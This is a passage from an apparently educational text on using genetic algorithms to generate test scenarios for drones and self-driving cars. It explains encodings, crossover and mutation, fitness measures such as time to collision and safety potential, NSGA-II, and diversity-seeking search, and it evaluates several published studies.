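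### Selection, crossover and mutation on a short list

Suppose a test consists of four numbers: the seconds until two drones are closest, the intruder's speed and vertical speed in metres per second, and the distance in metres by which the drones would miss each other if neither reacted. Here is a population of four such tests with invented scores.

| Test | Seconds | Speed | Vertical speed | Miss distance | Score |
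|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 25 | −3 | 10 | 900 |
| B | 22 | 40 | 2 | 60 | 400 |
| C | 35 | 30 | 0 | 80 | 150 |
| D | 25 | 45 | 4 | 95 | 100 |

A common way to choose parents is tournament selection. The program draws a few tests at random, and the one with the highest score becomes a parent. If it draws two from a population of N and may draw the same test twice, the test ranked r wins with probability

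(2(N − r) + 1) / N².

In this population, A wins 7 tournaments in 16, B wins 5, C wins 3 and D wins 1. Weak tests occasionally become parents, which preserves some variety. Selection depends only on the ranking, so A would win just as often with a score of 401. Larger tournaments favour the best tests more strongly. With three draws instead of two, A's share rises from 44% to 58%.

Suppose A and B are the parents. One-point crossover cuts both lists at the same place and swaps everything after the cut. A cut after the second number gives (30, 25, 2, 60) and (22, 40, −3, 10). Two-point crossover swaps only the numbers between two cuts. With cuts after the first and third numbers, the children are (30, 40, 2, 10) and (22, 25, −3, 60).

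How useful a child is depends on what made its parents dangerous. If A scored well because its drones were on course to pass within 10 metres of each other, the child (22, 40, −3, 10) keeps that property and adds B's faster intruder. If A scored well because its intruder was both slow and descending, the cut has separated the two numbers that together produced the high score.

The order of the numbers therefore also matters. In a list of L numbers, one-point crossover separates the numbers in positions i and j with probability (j − i)/(L − 1), where j is the later position. In a list of nine, neighbours stay together in seven of the eight possible cuts, while the first and last numbers are always separated. A tester who expects two numbers to act together should put them side by side. Separation matters less as the search goes on, because a swap does no harm once both parents have similar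 values.

Some crossover methods blend the parents' values instead of swapping them. In simulated binary crossover, two parent values p and q produce the children

½[(1 + β)p + (1 − β)q] and ½[(1 − β)p + (1 + β)q],

where β is a random number. For speeds of 25 and 40 and β = 0.8, the children get 26.5 and 38.5. If β is greater than 1, the children fall slightly outside the parents' range. A setting called the distribution index controls how far children tend to stray from their parents.

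Mutation supplies new values. Swapping alone could combine the values in the table into 4⁴ = 256 tests, but none would have an intruder flying at 37 metres per second. A mutation might turn (22, 40, −3, 10) into (22, 37, −3, 10). If mutations are too rare or too small, the population may fill with near-copies of one test. If they are too large and frequent, the search becomes little better than random testing. When two tests are almost identical, Humeniuk and Khomh also remove one of them.

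The program must then select which tests to keep. One option is to replace the whole population with the children. Humeniuk and Khomh instead merge 40 existing tests with 20 new ones and keep the best 40, so the search never loses its best test. However, if a simulation contains randomness and the program runs each test only once, a test that caused a crash by chance can stay in the population permanently.

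### Nine numbers for a drone encounter

The search by Zou and colleagues for weaknesses in their version of ACAS Xu shows the whole procedure on a small scale. They encode an encounter between two drones, the ownship and the intruder, as nine numbers:

- the ownship's ground speed and vertical speed;
- the time T until the drones reach their closest point of approach;
- the horizontal distance R, the angle θ and the vertical distance Y that give the intruder's position relative to the ownship at that moment;
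- the intruder's ground speed, bearing and vertical speed.

The ownship's starting position and bearing stay fixed, because the avoidance software responds only to where the drones are relative to each other. The remaining unknown is where the intruder starts. As in EnAcT, the program works backwards from the closest point:

intruder's start = ownship's start + T × (ownship's velocity) + offset − T × (intruder's velocity).

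R, θ and Y describe the offset from the ownship to the intruder. The program moves the ownship forward for T seconds, applies the offset to find where the intruder should be, and moves the intruder back along its own path for T seconds.

The program works out the intruder's starting position from the nine numbers, so the search can vary the intruder's speed while keeping the drones on a collision course. Suppose the drones are due to collide in 30 seconds, and a mutation raises the intruder's speed by 2 metres per second. The program moves the intruder's start back by 60 metres, and the drones still meet. With a more obvious encoding that lists both drones' starting positions and velocities, the same small change would put the intruder 60 metres past the meeting point when the ownship arrives, and the danger might be gone. Most random lists of this kind would also describe two drones that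 never come near each other.

The program scores each encounter from its 100 simulated runs. If d_k is the smallest distance between the drones in run k, the fitness is

F = (1/100) × Σ 10,000 / (1 + d_k), summed over the 100 runs.

A collision counts as a distance of zero and contributes the maximum of 10,000. To see how the score behaves, take an encounter with 85 collisions in which the drones come no closer than d = 499 in the other 15 runs. The distance is purely illustrative. Each collision contributes 10,000 and each other run contributes 10,000/500 = 20, so

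F = (85 × 10,000 + 15 × 20) / 100 = 8,503.

With 4 collisions and the same distance in the other 96 runs, the score is (40,000 + 1,920)/100, or about 419.

Repeated runs matter because a single run can give an encounter a high score by luck. In a single run, the encounter with 4 collisions in 100 would score either 10,000 or 20. If a population contained 200 encounters like it, about eight would get the top score, and the program would breed from them. Averaging over 100 runs leaves some noise, but far too little to confuse an encounter that usually ends in a collision with one that rarely does. If the true collision rate is 85%, for example, the measured rate typically varies by 3 or 4 percentage points.

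The score also rewards near misses. An encounter in which the drones always passed at d = 9 would score 1,000 without a single collision, more than double the 419 above. Rewarding near misses guides the search before it has found any collisions, though other fitness functions would weigh near misses against collisions differently.

The search ran 200 encounters in each of 5 generations, so its 100,000 runs covered only 1,000 different encounters. Most encounters in the first generation scored low, and high scores became more common with each generation.

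Most of the high-scoring encounters that Zou and colleagues inspected were the slow approaches from behind described earlier. The software may underestimate the risk in these encounters because the drones close so slowly. At a closing speed of 1 metre per second, drones 10 metres apart are nominally 10 seconds from a collision, but a small disturbance can make them collide much sooner. Checking whether the software issued any commands before these collisions would directly test this explanation.

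Even if this is right, the weakness may exist only in their version of ACAS Xu. Zou and colleagues believe their version captures the system's properties well enough to demonstrate the search, but they acknowledge that its table covers a limited grid of states and that interpolating between them can introduce inaccuracies. A difference in the interpolation or the simulated noise could create a weakness that the official software doesn't have, or hide one that it does. The study therefore provides better evidence about the search than about ACAS Xu.

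The search returns individual encounters and does not show whether each lies in a large dangerous region or is an isolated case, which a developer would also want to know. Zou and colleagues suggest finding such regions by grouping the logged encounters with a clustering program. They also say that only feedback from the ACAS Xu developers could establish how useful the encounters are.

### Roads that change a little at a time

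Crossover and mutation are useful only if changing a high-scoring test often produces another high-scoring test. This is likely when small changes in the encoding make small changes in the test, and those usually make small changes in the score. Otherwise, a child's score depends little on its parents' scores, and selecting high-scoring parents barely helps the search.

Tests of lane-keeping systems, which steer a car to keep it in its lane, show how much the choice of encoding matters. Each test is a road that must stay within the map, not cross itself, and not bend too sharply.

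One natural encoding is a list of points that the road runs through or near. With this encoding, a small change to one number can turn a trivial test into one that the car can pass only by braking. Suppose the points lie 10 metres apart on a straight road, and a mutation moves one of them 2 metres sideways. The road now bends there with a curvature of roughly 2 × 2/10² = 0.04 per metre, or a radius of 25 metres. At 70 kilometres an hour, the car would need a sideways acceleration of about one and a half times gravity to follow the bend, which is more than ordinary tyres can provide.

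The effect can also spread along the road. *Using genetic algorithms for automating automated lane‐keeping system testing* (2024), from Graz University of Technology, describes roads as parametric curves, in which changing the control points influences the whole shape. A child can therefore inherit the control points nearest a difficult bend but lose the bend because the other points have changed. The study used these curves to search for roads that force a car off its path. It compared several versions of the search with many settings, and population size had the most influence in every version. The best settings brought a significant improvement in only one version.

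Another approach builds the road from segments. *A search-based framework for automatic generation of testing environments for cyber–physical systems* (Humeniuk, Khomh and Antoniol, 2022) describes the AsFault tool, which represents each segment as a sequence of points and joins the segments together. Mutation replaces one segment. Crossover either splits two roads and joins the pieces, or recombines random subsets of their segments. Because crossover keeps each segment intact, a child road can inherit a whole bend. But combining pieces of valid roads may produce an invalid one. AsFault then retries the operation, and the chance that it gives up rises with each failed attempt.

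The Frenetic generator describes a road by how sharply it bends at each step along its length. If κ_i is the curvature of step i and Δs is the length of a step, the heading φ and position (x, y) follow from

φ_i = φ_{i−1} + κ_i Δs

x_i = x_{i−1} + Δs cos φ_i

y_i = y_{i−1} + Δs sin φ_i.

A small mutation in this encoding changes the driving task only slightly, but it can make the road break the rules about where it may lie. Suppose the steps are 10 metres long and a mutation raises one curvature by 0.01 per metre. The rest of the road then rotates by 0.1 radians, or about 6 degrees. The car still meets the same later bends in the same order, but a point 200 metres further on moves by about 20 metres, which can push the road off a small map or make it cross itself.

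This may help explain Frenetic's mixed record. Blattner, Kehrer and colleagues (2024), in *Diversity-guided Search Exploration for Self-driving Cars Test Generation through Frenet Space Encoding*, report that about half of its tests are valid and have naturally smooth curves. They call that share relatively high for this kind of generator, but the program still discards about half of the roads it generates.

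Some large changes to a curvature list leave the difficulty much the same. Humeniuk and Khomh use mutations from Frenetic's software library, including changing the signs of all the curvatures, which produces a mirror image of the road, and reversing their order, which gives much the same bends in the opposite sequence. Almost every number changes, but a car that struggled with the original road will often struggle with the new one. The tests need to stay related in ways that affect the system, and a tester can design mutations to preserve this.

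Mutations can also undo the benefits of a good encoding. In their own generator, Frenilla, Blattner and colleagues use lists of 50 curvatures. One mutation picks a random place on the road and sets the curvatures within three places of it to a random value between −0.7 and 0.7. A curvature of 0.7 means a radius of about 1.4 metres, which is too tight for any car. Their validity check accepts only curvatures between −0.1 and 0.1, so if the program draws all values with equal probability, only one new bend in seven is within the limit.

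Blattner and colleagues found that their high-scoring roads had segments that were not smooth, so they added a step that fits a smooth curve through the new values. Smoothing can bring some excessive bends back within the limit, but it also means that the program doesn't score exactly the road that crossover and mutation produced. After smoothing, the program removes roads that bend too sharply, leave the map or cross themselves. The researchers found no self-crossing roads among the 1,174 they ran, as one would expect after that filter.

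AmbieGen, the framework by Humeniuk and colleagues, encodes each test as a table. Each column describes one element, such as a road segment, and each row holds one property, such as length or turning angle. Crossover swaps whole columns, so it never separates a segment's length from its angle. The parents can have different numbers of segments as long as the cut falls within the shorter road. One mutation changes a single value, while the others exchange or shuffle the properties of several segments.

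The same kind of table can describe a room with obstacles for a mobile robot, or a temperature schedule for a thermostat. Each column of the thermostat's table gives a target temperature, how long it lasts and which of seven models of the room applies. Humeniuk and colleagues give a score of zero to any schedule with a jump of 5 degrees or more between neighbouring temperatures. During the search, a schedule with a 4-degree jump may therefore score very well, but raising one temperature by a single degree can reduce its score to zero.

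AmbieGen scores tests with a simplified model of the system and runs only the final candidates in a full simulator. For the thermostat, it evaluated 50,000 schedules in about two minutes. To avoid starting with tests that are unlikely to reveal failures, it chooses each segment type in the first roads based on the previous segment's type, which makes long runs of straight road unlikely. In two hours, AmbieGen revealed an average of 9 failures in the robot and 14 in the car.

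### Traffic that can change completely

Road layouts don't include other traffic. Many generators that do include it represent a scenario as a list of vehicles and pedestrians, and crossover moves a whole vehicle from one scenario to another without changing its route or size. The search can therefore combine existing road users but hardly create new ones. In *SCENORITA*, Huai, Almanee and colleagues (2023) wanted the search to be able to change every property of a road user. They tested the planning software of Apollo, an open-source driving system from the Chinese company Baidu.

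In scenoRITA, each individual in the genetic algorithm is one road user rather than a whole scenario. Nine values describe it: identification number, start position, end position, length, width, height, speed, type (vehicle, bicycle or pedestrian) and whether it moves. A scenario is a group of 10 to 30 road users around the self-driving car. Two-point crossover exchanges values between two road users in the same scenario, and mutation can change a single value or add or remove a road user.

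This freedom produces some invalid offspring. If a car and a pedestrian exchange speeds, the pedestrian may end up moving at 50 kilometres an hour. The program detects this and replaces the speed with a random value in the permitted range for pedestrians, 4.5 to 10.5 kilometres an hour, so the new speed comes from neither parent. The type determines which values the other numbers may take, so changing it can force a new speed and a new size at the same time.

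Positions raise a similar difficulty, because moving the start a few metres into the opposite lane could send a vehicle on a completely different route. The start and end must lie on a route that follows the direction of traffic. The program checks this and corrects bad positions using the driving software's path-finding algorithms. This encoding allows far more tests than one with fixed routes, but neighbouring lists are less likely to describe similar tests.

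Scoring road users individually is also a problem, because most of the scores don't measure what each one did. The program uses five scores, which measure how close the self-driving car came to a collision, how fast it drove compared with the limit, how long it straddled two lanes, and how hard it accelerated and braked. As Huai and colleagues define them, only the collision score depends on which road user the program is scoring. The other four are the same for every road user in a scenario. If the car brakes hard because a cyclist cuts in, a parked van three streets away gets the same braking score as the cyclist. Selection within the scenario can therefore distinguish between road users only by how close they came to the car.

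Even so, across 20 searches of 12 hours each on four maps of Californian streets, scenoRITA found 1,146 unique violations, compared with 7 for the generator AV-FUZZER and 37 for another generator, AutoFuzz. "Unique" means that a clustering program removed duplicates within each search, so a violation that turned up in several searches may be counted several times. Of the violations, 62 were collisions and 565 were lane changes that took too long.

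These totals exaggerate the difference, because the three programs did not run for the same time or on the same maps. The closest comparison is with AV-FUZZER, since both programs ran five 12-hour searches on the San Francisco map. In those searches, scenoRITA found 431 unique violations and AV-FUZZER found 7. Part of the gap came from scenoRITA's lighter simulator, which let it run about nine times as many scenarios per hour. Per scenario, it still found nearly seven times as many violations, but AV-FUZZER tested only driving along a single straight lane.

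AutoFuzz ran for only five hours in total because its suggested settings did not allow longer searches. On the same map, scenoRITA found 305 unique violations in 60 hours, or about 5 an hour, compared with 7 an hour for AutoFuzz. Comparing hourly rates favors short searches because new violations tend to become rarer as a search continues. Huai and colleagues also found faults in AutoFuzz's simulator that prevented Apollo from detecting pedestrians.

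The experiment therefore shows that the complete scenoRITA system is productive, but it does not isolate the encoding's contribution. A fairer test would change only the encoding and keep the simulator, maps and scores the same. The clearest benefit of flexible routes may be that they helped the researchers find a fault. When the researchers sent the car all over the map, it stopped permanently at certain places. They traced the cause to an error in the map, and Apollo's developers accepted their correction.

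### Situations and faults in one search

A test can also include a fault inside the vehicle. The US Navy researchers searched for combinations of faults in 1993, while most of the programs above vary only the surroundings. Searching over faults and surroundings together makes sense because a fault may be harmless in one situation and serious in another. For example, a position error of two metres matters little in an empty field but can put a vehicle in the wrong lane on a road.

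*Unsupervised testing of autonomy software* (Hickey and Vlahopoulos, 2026) presents a genetic algorithm that searches scenarios and faults jointly. The tool intercepts messages between parts of the autonomy software, alters them and sends them on, without modifying the software itself. Hickey and Vlahopoulos tried it on the Robotics Technology Kernel, an autonomy program for ground vehicles, in a simulated Army-related convoy. The lead vehicle followed a set path, and the software drove the vehicle behind it.

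The faults were three attacks on GPS: one blocked the position messages, one added a constant error to the reported position, and one added an error that grew over time. The search varied only when an attack began, how long it lasted and how strong it was, so the demonstration shows what a search for faults can do, but not yet what a joint search adds.

The search found several kinds of failure, including large gaps in the convoy, drift off the path and missions that ran out of time. In the last generation, an offset of 1.1 metres was enough to cause a failure if the error also grew by 0.1 metres per second. After a minute, the position would be wrong by 7.1 metres. An engineer who tested only constant errors of one or two metres might conclude that the software tolerates them.

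Hickey and Vlahopoulos compare each run with a fault-free run, which lets the search distinguish a clean completion from a mission that barely succeeded. They report that the resulting drift failures resemble behaviour previously observed in tests with GPS position errors. This is evidence that the failures are realistic, although the demonstration covered one program and one type of convoy.

The kind of fault is awkward to encode because it is a category rather than a quantity. No value lies halfway between blocking a signal and shifting it, and a "strength" of 3 cannot mean the same thing for a constant error as for a growing one. If the genetic algorithm changes the kind of fault but keeps the other numbers, the new test may have little in common with the old one. A tester can reduce this problem by giving each kind of fault its own set of numbers, though this makes the encoding longer.

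### Encodings that a neural network learns

In RILaST, a system by Humeniuk and Khomh, the genetic algorithm varies the obstacles or bends indirectly. It changes a list of numbers called a latent vector, which a neural network converts into a test.

Their original encoding for the drone shows why this might help. The first of its 19 numbers is the number of boxes in the drone's way, and the others give the position, size and rotation of up to three boxes. Changing the first number from 3 to 2 removes a whole box. If it is 1, twelve of the remaining numbers have no effect, so mutating them doesn't change the test. Boxes must not overlap or block the route completely, so moving one slightly can also make a good test invalid. The road encoding, a list of 17 curvatures, has the weaknesses of curvature lists described above.

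The network is a variational autoencoder. One half, the encoder, turns a test x into a range of likely latent vectors z, and the other half, the decoder, turns a latent vector back into a test. Training maximises

E[log p(x | z)] − D(q(z | x) ‖ p(z)).

The first term is large if the decoder reproduces the original test accurately. In the second term, D measures how far the encoder's distribution q(z | x) is from a standard normal distribution p(z), so training keeps the latent vectors close together around zero. Because the encoder produces a range of vectors for each test, the decoder has to turn nearby vectors into similar tests, and crossover and mutation depend on this smoothness.

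To train the network, Humeniuk and Khomh first collected 10,000 difficult tests. They ran 50 genetic searches, scoring tests with a quick calculation instead of the full simulator, and kept the 200 tests in the last generation of each search. For the drone, the score was the length of the route that a path-planning program found around the boxes, since a long detour suggests a hard flight. For the car, it was the sharpness of the road's tightest bend. The main search then varied latent vectors and scored the decoded tests in the simulator. A drone test counted as a failure if the drone came within 1.5 metres of a box, and a road test if more than 85% of the car left the lane.

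The researchers also trained a second network on 10,000 random valid tests. Comparing it with the first separates the effect of a smoother encoding from that of training on difficult tests. The table shows the number of failures the best search found with each encoding, divided by the best result with the original encoding.

| Encoding | Drone among boxes | Car on a road |
|---|---|---|
| Original list of numbers | 1 | 1 |
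| Network trained on random tests | about 1 | 1.7 |
| Network trained on difficult tests | 3.6 | 4.1 |

For the drone, the learned encoding gave no clear advantage on its own, and nearly all the improvement came from the difficult examples. For the car, both the encoding and the difficult examples contributed. A smoother encoding can therefore help, but the larger gain came from steering the search towards tests that were likely to be hard. The latent vectors were as long as the original lists, so the improvement did not come from a smaller search space.

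During its search, AmbieGen uses the score that takes little compute, without a network. RILaST found 59% more drone failures than AmbieGen and three times as many car failures. A drone-testing tool called TUMB found a third more failures than RILaST, but RILaST's failures scored 2.35 times as high on the researchers' measure of diversity.

The best crossover and mutation methods also depended on the encoding. In the original encoding of the roads, operations designed for curvature lists worked better than standard ones. In the learned encodings, the standard operations found more failures for both the car and the drone. A tester with a suitable network might therefore not need to design special mutations, but must collect examples and train the network. Training took about 15 minutes for each system.

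A decoder mostly produces tests that resemble its training examples. If the quickly computed score is higher for roads with sharp bends, the network learns to make such roads. The search would then probably miss a car that can pass every hairpin but fails on a gentle curve after a long straight.

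## Choosing what the search should maximise

A genetic algorithm finds tests that score well, which are not always the tests the engineers wanted. If the score rises as the distance to the nearest car shrinks, the population fills with close passes, many of them harmless passes in slow traffic. A badly chosen fitness function is hard to notice, because the search still returns plenty of high-scoring tests.

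To write a fitness function, testers start from a safety requirement and look for a quantity in the simulation record that changes gradually as the system gets closer to violating that requirement. They then reduce the run to one number, usually the quantity's value at the worst moment.

### Why pass or fail is not enough

If the score is simply the test oracle's verdict, 1 for a failure and 0 for a pass, a car that misses a pedestrian by 10 cm scores the same as one that never meets a pedestrian. As long as every test scores zero, the program picks parents at random, and the genetic algorithm is just a complicated form of random testing. If one random test in 10,000 fails and the budget allows 1,000 simulations, the chance that 1,000 random tests all pass is 0.9999^1000, or about 90%.

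Ben Abdessalem, Nejati and colleagues (2018), in *Testing Vision-Based Control Systems Using Learnable Evolutionary Algorithms*, kept the yes-or-no rule and the score apart. They tested an automated emergency braking system, which brakes when its sensors detect a pedestrian ahead. A test counted as critical if it met three conditions:

- the pedestrian came within 50 centimetres of the camera's field of view;
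- the system was more than 50% certain that it had detected a pedestrian;
- the car hit the pedestrian at more than 30 kilometres an hour.

The researchers used this rule to label finished tests. For the search, they dropped the thresholds and scored each test directly on distance, certainty and impact speed. A collision at 28 kilometres an hour is not critical under the rule, but it scores much better than an uneventful drive, so the search can build on it.

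Impact speed still can't guide the search until there is a collision. The researchers set it to −1 for every test without one, whether the car missed by a centimetre or by 50 metres, so only the other two quantities distinguish those tests. A tester could replace −1 with the negative of the smallest distance between the car and the pedestrian. The score would then rise as the car got closer and, once there was a collision, keep rising with impact speed.

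The choice of quantities also steers the search towards collisions with pedestrians whom the system recognised, because tests score higher when certainty is high. This suits a test of the braking decision. But if the camera misses a pedestrian altogether, the certainty is low and the test loses points, even though the collision is just as dangerous for the pedestrian.

### Five measures of danger on the road

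The simplest measure is the least distance between two road users over the run. If their positions at time t are p₁(t) and p₂(t), it is

D = min ‖p₁(t) − p₂(t)‖, taken over all t.

Time to collision is the time until they would hit each other if both kept their speed and course. When a car drives straight at something, with a gap d(t) that shrinks at speed c(t), the worst value is

T = min d(t)/c(t), taken over the moments when c(t) is above zero.

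The time to collision, T, is undefined if the gap never shrinks, so the program needs a large substitute value for such runs. In 2016, *Testing Advanced Driver Assistance Systems using Multi-objective Search and Neural Networks* (Ben Abdessalem, Nejati and colleagues) used both minimum distance and time to collision.

Testers can also compute how hard the car would have to brake to avoid the collision. If whatever is ahead keeps its speed, the required deceleration is

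B = max c(t)²/(2d(t)), taken over the same moments.

For lane keeping, let w be the width of the lane, b the width of the car, and y(t) the sideways distance from the centre of the lane to the centre of the car. The departure from the lane is

L = max |y(t)| + b/2 − w/2.

In a lane 3.7 metres wide, a car 1.8 metres wide that drifts 0.5 metres off centre scores −0.45. If it drifts 1.2 metres, it is 0.25 metres over the line and scores 0.25. The negative scores are useful because they measure how close the car came to leaving the lane. If they were replaced with zero, every test in which the car stays in its lane would score the same, and the search would again have nothing to guide it.

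In 2020, Li, Li and colleagues, in *AV-FUZZER*, combined distance and speed in what they call the safety potential:

δ(t) = d_safe(t) − d_stop(t).

Here d_safe is how far the car can travel without hitting anything, and d_stop is how far it would travel while braking to a stop at the maximum comfortable deceleration, a. At speed v, d_stop is v²/(2a). The program calculates δ along and across the direction of travel four times a second. A test's fitness is the lowest value of δ, which the search tries to minimise.

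The test that ranks as most dangerous can change with the measure. The table shows three invented cases of a car heading for a stationary obstacle, assuming a comfortable deceleration of 4 metres per second squared.

| Speed | Distance | Time to collision | Braking needed | Safety potential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 m/s | 2 m | 2.0 s | 0.25 m/s² | 1.9 m |
| 10 m/s | 15 m | 1.5 s | 3.3 m/s² | 2.5 m |
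| 20 m/s | 40 m | 2.0 s | 5.0 m/s² | −10 m |

The creeping car is in the most danger by distance, and the car at 10 metres per second is in the most danger by time to collision. The fast car, the only one that can no longer stop comfortably, is in the most danger by both braking needed and safety potential. These two measures always agree on whether a car can stop comfortably, because δ drops below zero exactly when the car needs more than the comfortable deceleration. They rank the other two cars differently because the creeping car has fewer metres to spare but hardly needs to brake.

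One collision that Li and colleagues found illustrates the measures. Baidu's Apollo was following a car that hit a stationary vehicle and stopped abruptly. Apollo began to brake 7.3 metres away at 41 kilometres an hour, but the researchers put its shortest stopping distance at 8.75 metres. At that moment the time to collision was 0.64 seconds, the car needed to brake at 8.9 metres per second squared, and it had 1.45 metres too little room to stop. With only comfortable braking, as in the definition of δ, the shortfall would have been larger. Shortly before, while both cars were moving at similar speeds, the time to collision would have given little warning, because it assumes that the car ahead keeps going.

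### Several requirements at once

A test's outcome can be bad in more than one respect. When a car passes a pedestrian, for example, smaller distances and higher speeds are worse. Suppose the car passes at 2 metres and 30 kilometres an hour in test A, at 1 metre and 20 kilometres an hour in test B, and at 3 metres and 25 kilometres an hour in test C.

The simplest way to rank these tests is a weighted sum, such as

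score = speed − w × distance.

With w = 5, A scores 20, B scores 15 and C scores 10. With w = 15, A scores 0, B scores 5 and C scores −20. The ranking of A and B changes at w = 10, so the tester has to decide in advance whether a metre matters more than 10 kilometres an hour, which few safety requirements specify. The weight also depends on the units. If the distances are changed to centimetres without dividing the weight by 100, speed has almost no effect on the score.

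Under a weighted sum, a useful test may also fail to score highest at any weight. For example, in another test, D, the car passes at 1.6 metres and 24 kilometres an hour. D is a compromise between A and B because it is closer than A and faster than B. Yet at w = 10, A and B both score 10 and D scores 8. A scores highest at smaller weights and B at larger ones, so D does not score highest at any weight.

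Non-dominated sorting compares tests without weighting the measures. One test dominates another if it is at least as bad on every measure and worse on at least one. Test A dominates test C because the car in A is closer and faster. The car is closer in B but faster in A, so neither test dominates the other and the search keeps both.

The most common algorithm of this kind is NSGA-II (Non-dominated Sorting Genetic Algorithm II). In each generation, it merges the old and new tests and puts those that no other test dominates into a first front, here A, B and D. It then repeats this with the remaining tests, so C forms the second front. It fills the next population front by front, starting with the first.

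If a front has more tests than there are places left, NSGA-II uses the crowding distance to choose between them. For each measure, it divides the gap between a test's two neighbours in the front by the front's range on that measure, then adds up the results. It keeps the tests at either end of the front first, then those with the most space around them, so if only two places were left, A and B would stay and D would go.

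NSGA-II works less well with many measures. If the measures are independent and there are no ties, the chance that one of two random tests dominates the other is 2/2^k for k measures. This is a half with two measures but 1 in 512 with ten, so with ten nearly every test ends up in the first front and the sorting hardly guides the search. The front can also contain tests that are extreme on one measure and harmless otherwise, such as one where a car stands still 10 centimetres from a pedestrian.

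In a 2016 study, Ben Abdessalem and colleagues used NSGA-II to test PeVi, a system that warns drivers of pedestrians in poor visibility. They minimised the distance from the pedestrian to the car, the distance from the pedestrian to the red warning area directly ahead of the car, and the time to collision. They did not add these three measures together because distance and time are different quantities, and because engineers wanted to see how critical factors interact.

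None of these measures depends on how well PeVi detects pedestrians, because the car and the pedestrian move at constant speeds and PeVi only displays warnings. The search therefore found situations that should be difficult for any pedestrian detector. These were still useful, because in some of them PeVi missed a pedestrian in the red area or reacted very late, and an expert at the manufacturer confirmed that manual testing had not produced such scenarios. A search for weaknesses specific to PeVi would need a score that includes its detections. The later study of emergency braking used a score of this kind.

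### Finding more than one kind of failure

A search that has found one good way to cause a collision tends to find it again. Near misses score highest, so the search selects them as parents, and their children are mostly near misses of the same kind. Scenarios with other hazards disappear from the population before the search has developed them.

AV-Fuzzer, which scenoRITA was compared with, adds a local search and a restart to its genetic algorithm, and both affect this problem. Its tests are sequences of manoeuvres for the other vehicles, such as accelerating or changing lanes. When a scenario comes close to a collision, the local search pauses the main one and tries variants of that scenario at twice the usual mutation rate. This helps turn near misses into collisions, but it produces more collisions of the same kind. The restart happens when the fitness stops improving on the average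 of the last five generations. AV-Fuzzer then draws 1,000 random scenarios, projects the vehicles' paths without simulating them, and starts again from those that differ most from everything it has tried.

In 20 hours, or about 330 simulations, AV-Fuzzer found 13 collisions on a motorway and a city street. A reinforcement learning method found 5 in the same time and random testing found 1. Li and colleagues sorted the 13 collisions into five types by the vehicles' movements and the likely flaws in Apollo. In one type, Apollo mistook two cars driving side by side for a single car in the next lane. Another 180 hours produced 46 more collisions but no new type. The researchers read this as a sign that the search was saturated, but it could equally mean that the search could not easily reach other types.

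Later results support the second reading. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Conflicts to Collisions*, ran AV-Fuzzer on a newer version of Apollo and found that most of the collisions in a stretch of 100 tests were of one type. They attribute this to the score, which ignores hazards that have not yet brought the vehicles very close. For example, two cars that reach a merging point four seconds apart never come near each other, but a modest change of speed could make them collide.

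Their own method looks for conflicts first and collisions second. On the road, they define a conflict as two vehicles reaching the same place within 3 seconds of each other, a definition unrelated to the separation rules for aircraft. In the first stage, a scenario's fitness is the number of conflicts it contains. The program looks for pairs of vehicles that reach the same place up to 15 seconds apart. To narrow the gap, it then speeds up or slows down the other vehicle by 1 metre per second until that vehicle reaches the place.

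After five rounds, the scenario with the most conflicts enters the second stage. If it has N conflicts with time gaps Δt₁ to Δt_N, its fitness is

F = (1/N) × Σ (3 − Δt_i) + (3 − Δt_min),

where Δt_min is the smallest gap. With gaps of 2.5, 1 and 0.5 seconds, the average in the first term is 1.67 and the second term is 2.5, so F is 4.17. The mutations are also more specific, for example making a vehicle ahead of Apollo brake just before the two would meet.

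Under this formula, a scenario with only the 0.5-second conflict would score 5, so removing the two milder conflicts improves the score. The second stage can therefore undo some of the variety the first built up. This may matter little, because each second stage lasts only five rounds.

Chen and colleagues compared their method with AV-Fuzzer and with MOSAT, a generator that mutates whole patterns of manoeuvres. They also tested two reduced versions of their own method. The table gives averages over three runs of 1,600 simulations each, on a straight road with two other vehicles.

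| Method | Collisions | Types of collision |
|---|---|---|
| Both stages | 310 | 11 |
| Second stage only | 197 | 7 |
| Second stage only, with random mutations | 123 | 4 |
| AV-Fuzzer | 302 | 5 |
| MOSAT | 266 | 9 |

AV-Fuzzer caused almost as many collisions as the full method but fewer than half as many types of collision, so counting failures alone would have hidden the difference. The reduced versions show that the more specific mutations also helped, so the search for conflicts accounts for only part of the gain. The full method's lead over MOSAT is less certain than its large lead over AV-Fuzzer, because the full method found 9, 12 and 11 types in its three runs, while MOSAT averaged 9 and reached its first collision sooner.

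Counting conflicts rewards variety only indirectly, because ten conflicts of the same kind count as much as ten different ones. EVITA, a generator that Cavaleri, Gambi and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Testing of Interacting Autonomous Vehicles*, describe, rewards difference explicitly. Each of its scenarios contains several self-driving cars that run the same software and react to each other. An interaction occurs when a car changes its planned path, probably because of something nearby such as another car or a traffic light. EVITA uses NSGA-II with these three objectives:

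- maximise the number of interactions, added up over all cars and time steps;
- maximise the difference from earlier scenarios, V(s) = min ‖c(s) − c(s′)‖ over all earlier scenarios s′;
- minimise the number of cars, which makes the scenario easier to understand.

c(s) lists how many changes of plan moved a car forwards, backwards, left, right or diagonally. An exact repeat of an earlier scenario gets V = 0, however dangerous it is, which steers the search towards different scenarios.

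However, V depends on the number of changes of plan as well as their variety. Suppose the only earlier scenario had 10 changes to the left. A new scenario with 10 changes to the right gets V = √(10² + 10²), or about 14. A scenario with 30 changes to the left gets V = 20, although it contains no new type of change. Using each direction's share of the total instead of the raw count would remove this effect.

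Cavaleri and colleagues compared EVITA with DoppelTest, which also tests several self-driving cars together but uses the test oracles directly as fitness functions. They argue that using the oracles this way makes a search find the same problems repeatedly. In tests of Apollo on a city street, EVITA found 53 collisions and DoppelTest found 30. EVITA's collisions fell into 14 kinds and DoppelTest's into 4 when grouped by point of impact, speed and angle.

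The researchers conclude that more varied interactions lead to more varied collisions. Their results on motorways and suburban roads, with a different driving system, fit this explanation because EVITA led in both interactions and collisions. The city results fit it less well. The two programs caused a similar number of interactions there, and EVITA's were slightly less varied. Something else must have contributed to its lead in collisions, but the experiment does not test the three objectives separately.

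The effect of rewarding difference also depends on how it is measured. If the program compares lists of curvatures, a road and its mirror image count as very different tests. Comparing what the system did, as EVITA does, partly avoids this problem. With either measure, the search has to weigh difference against danger, or it will collect varied tests in which nothing goes wrong.

### Searching for boundaries between behaviours

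The test with the worst score may be so extreme that it reveals little about the system. Any car travelling at 90 kilometres an hour will hit a pedestrian who steps out one metre ahead of it. In *Adaptive generation of challenging scenarios for testing and evaluation of autonomous vehicles*, Mullins, Stankiewicz and colleagues (2018) instead search for performance boundaries, where a small change in the test changes the kind of outcome.

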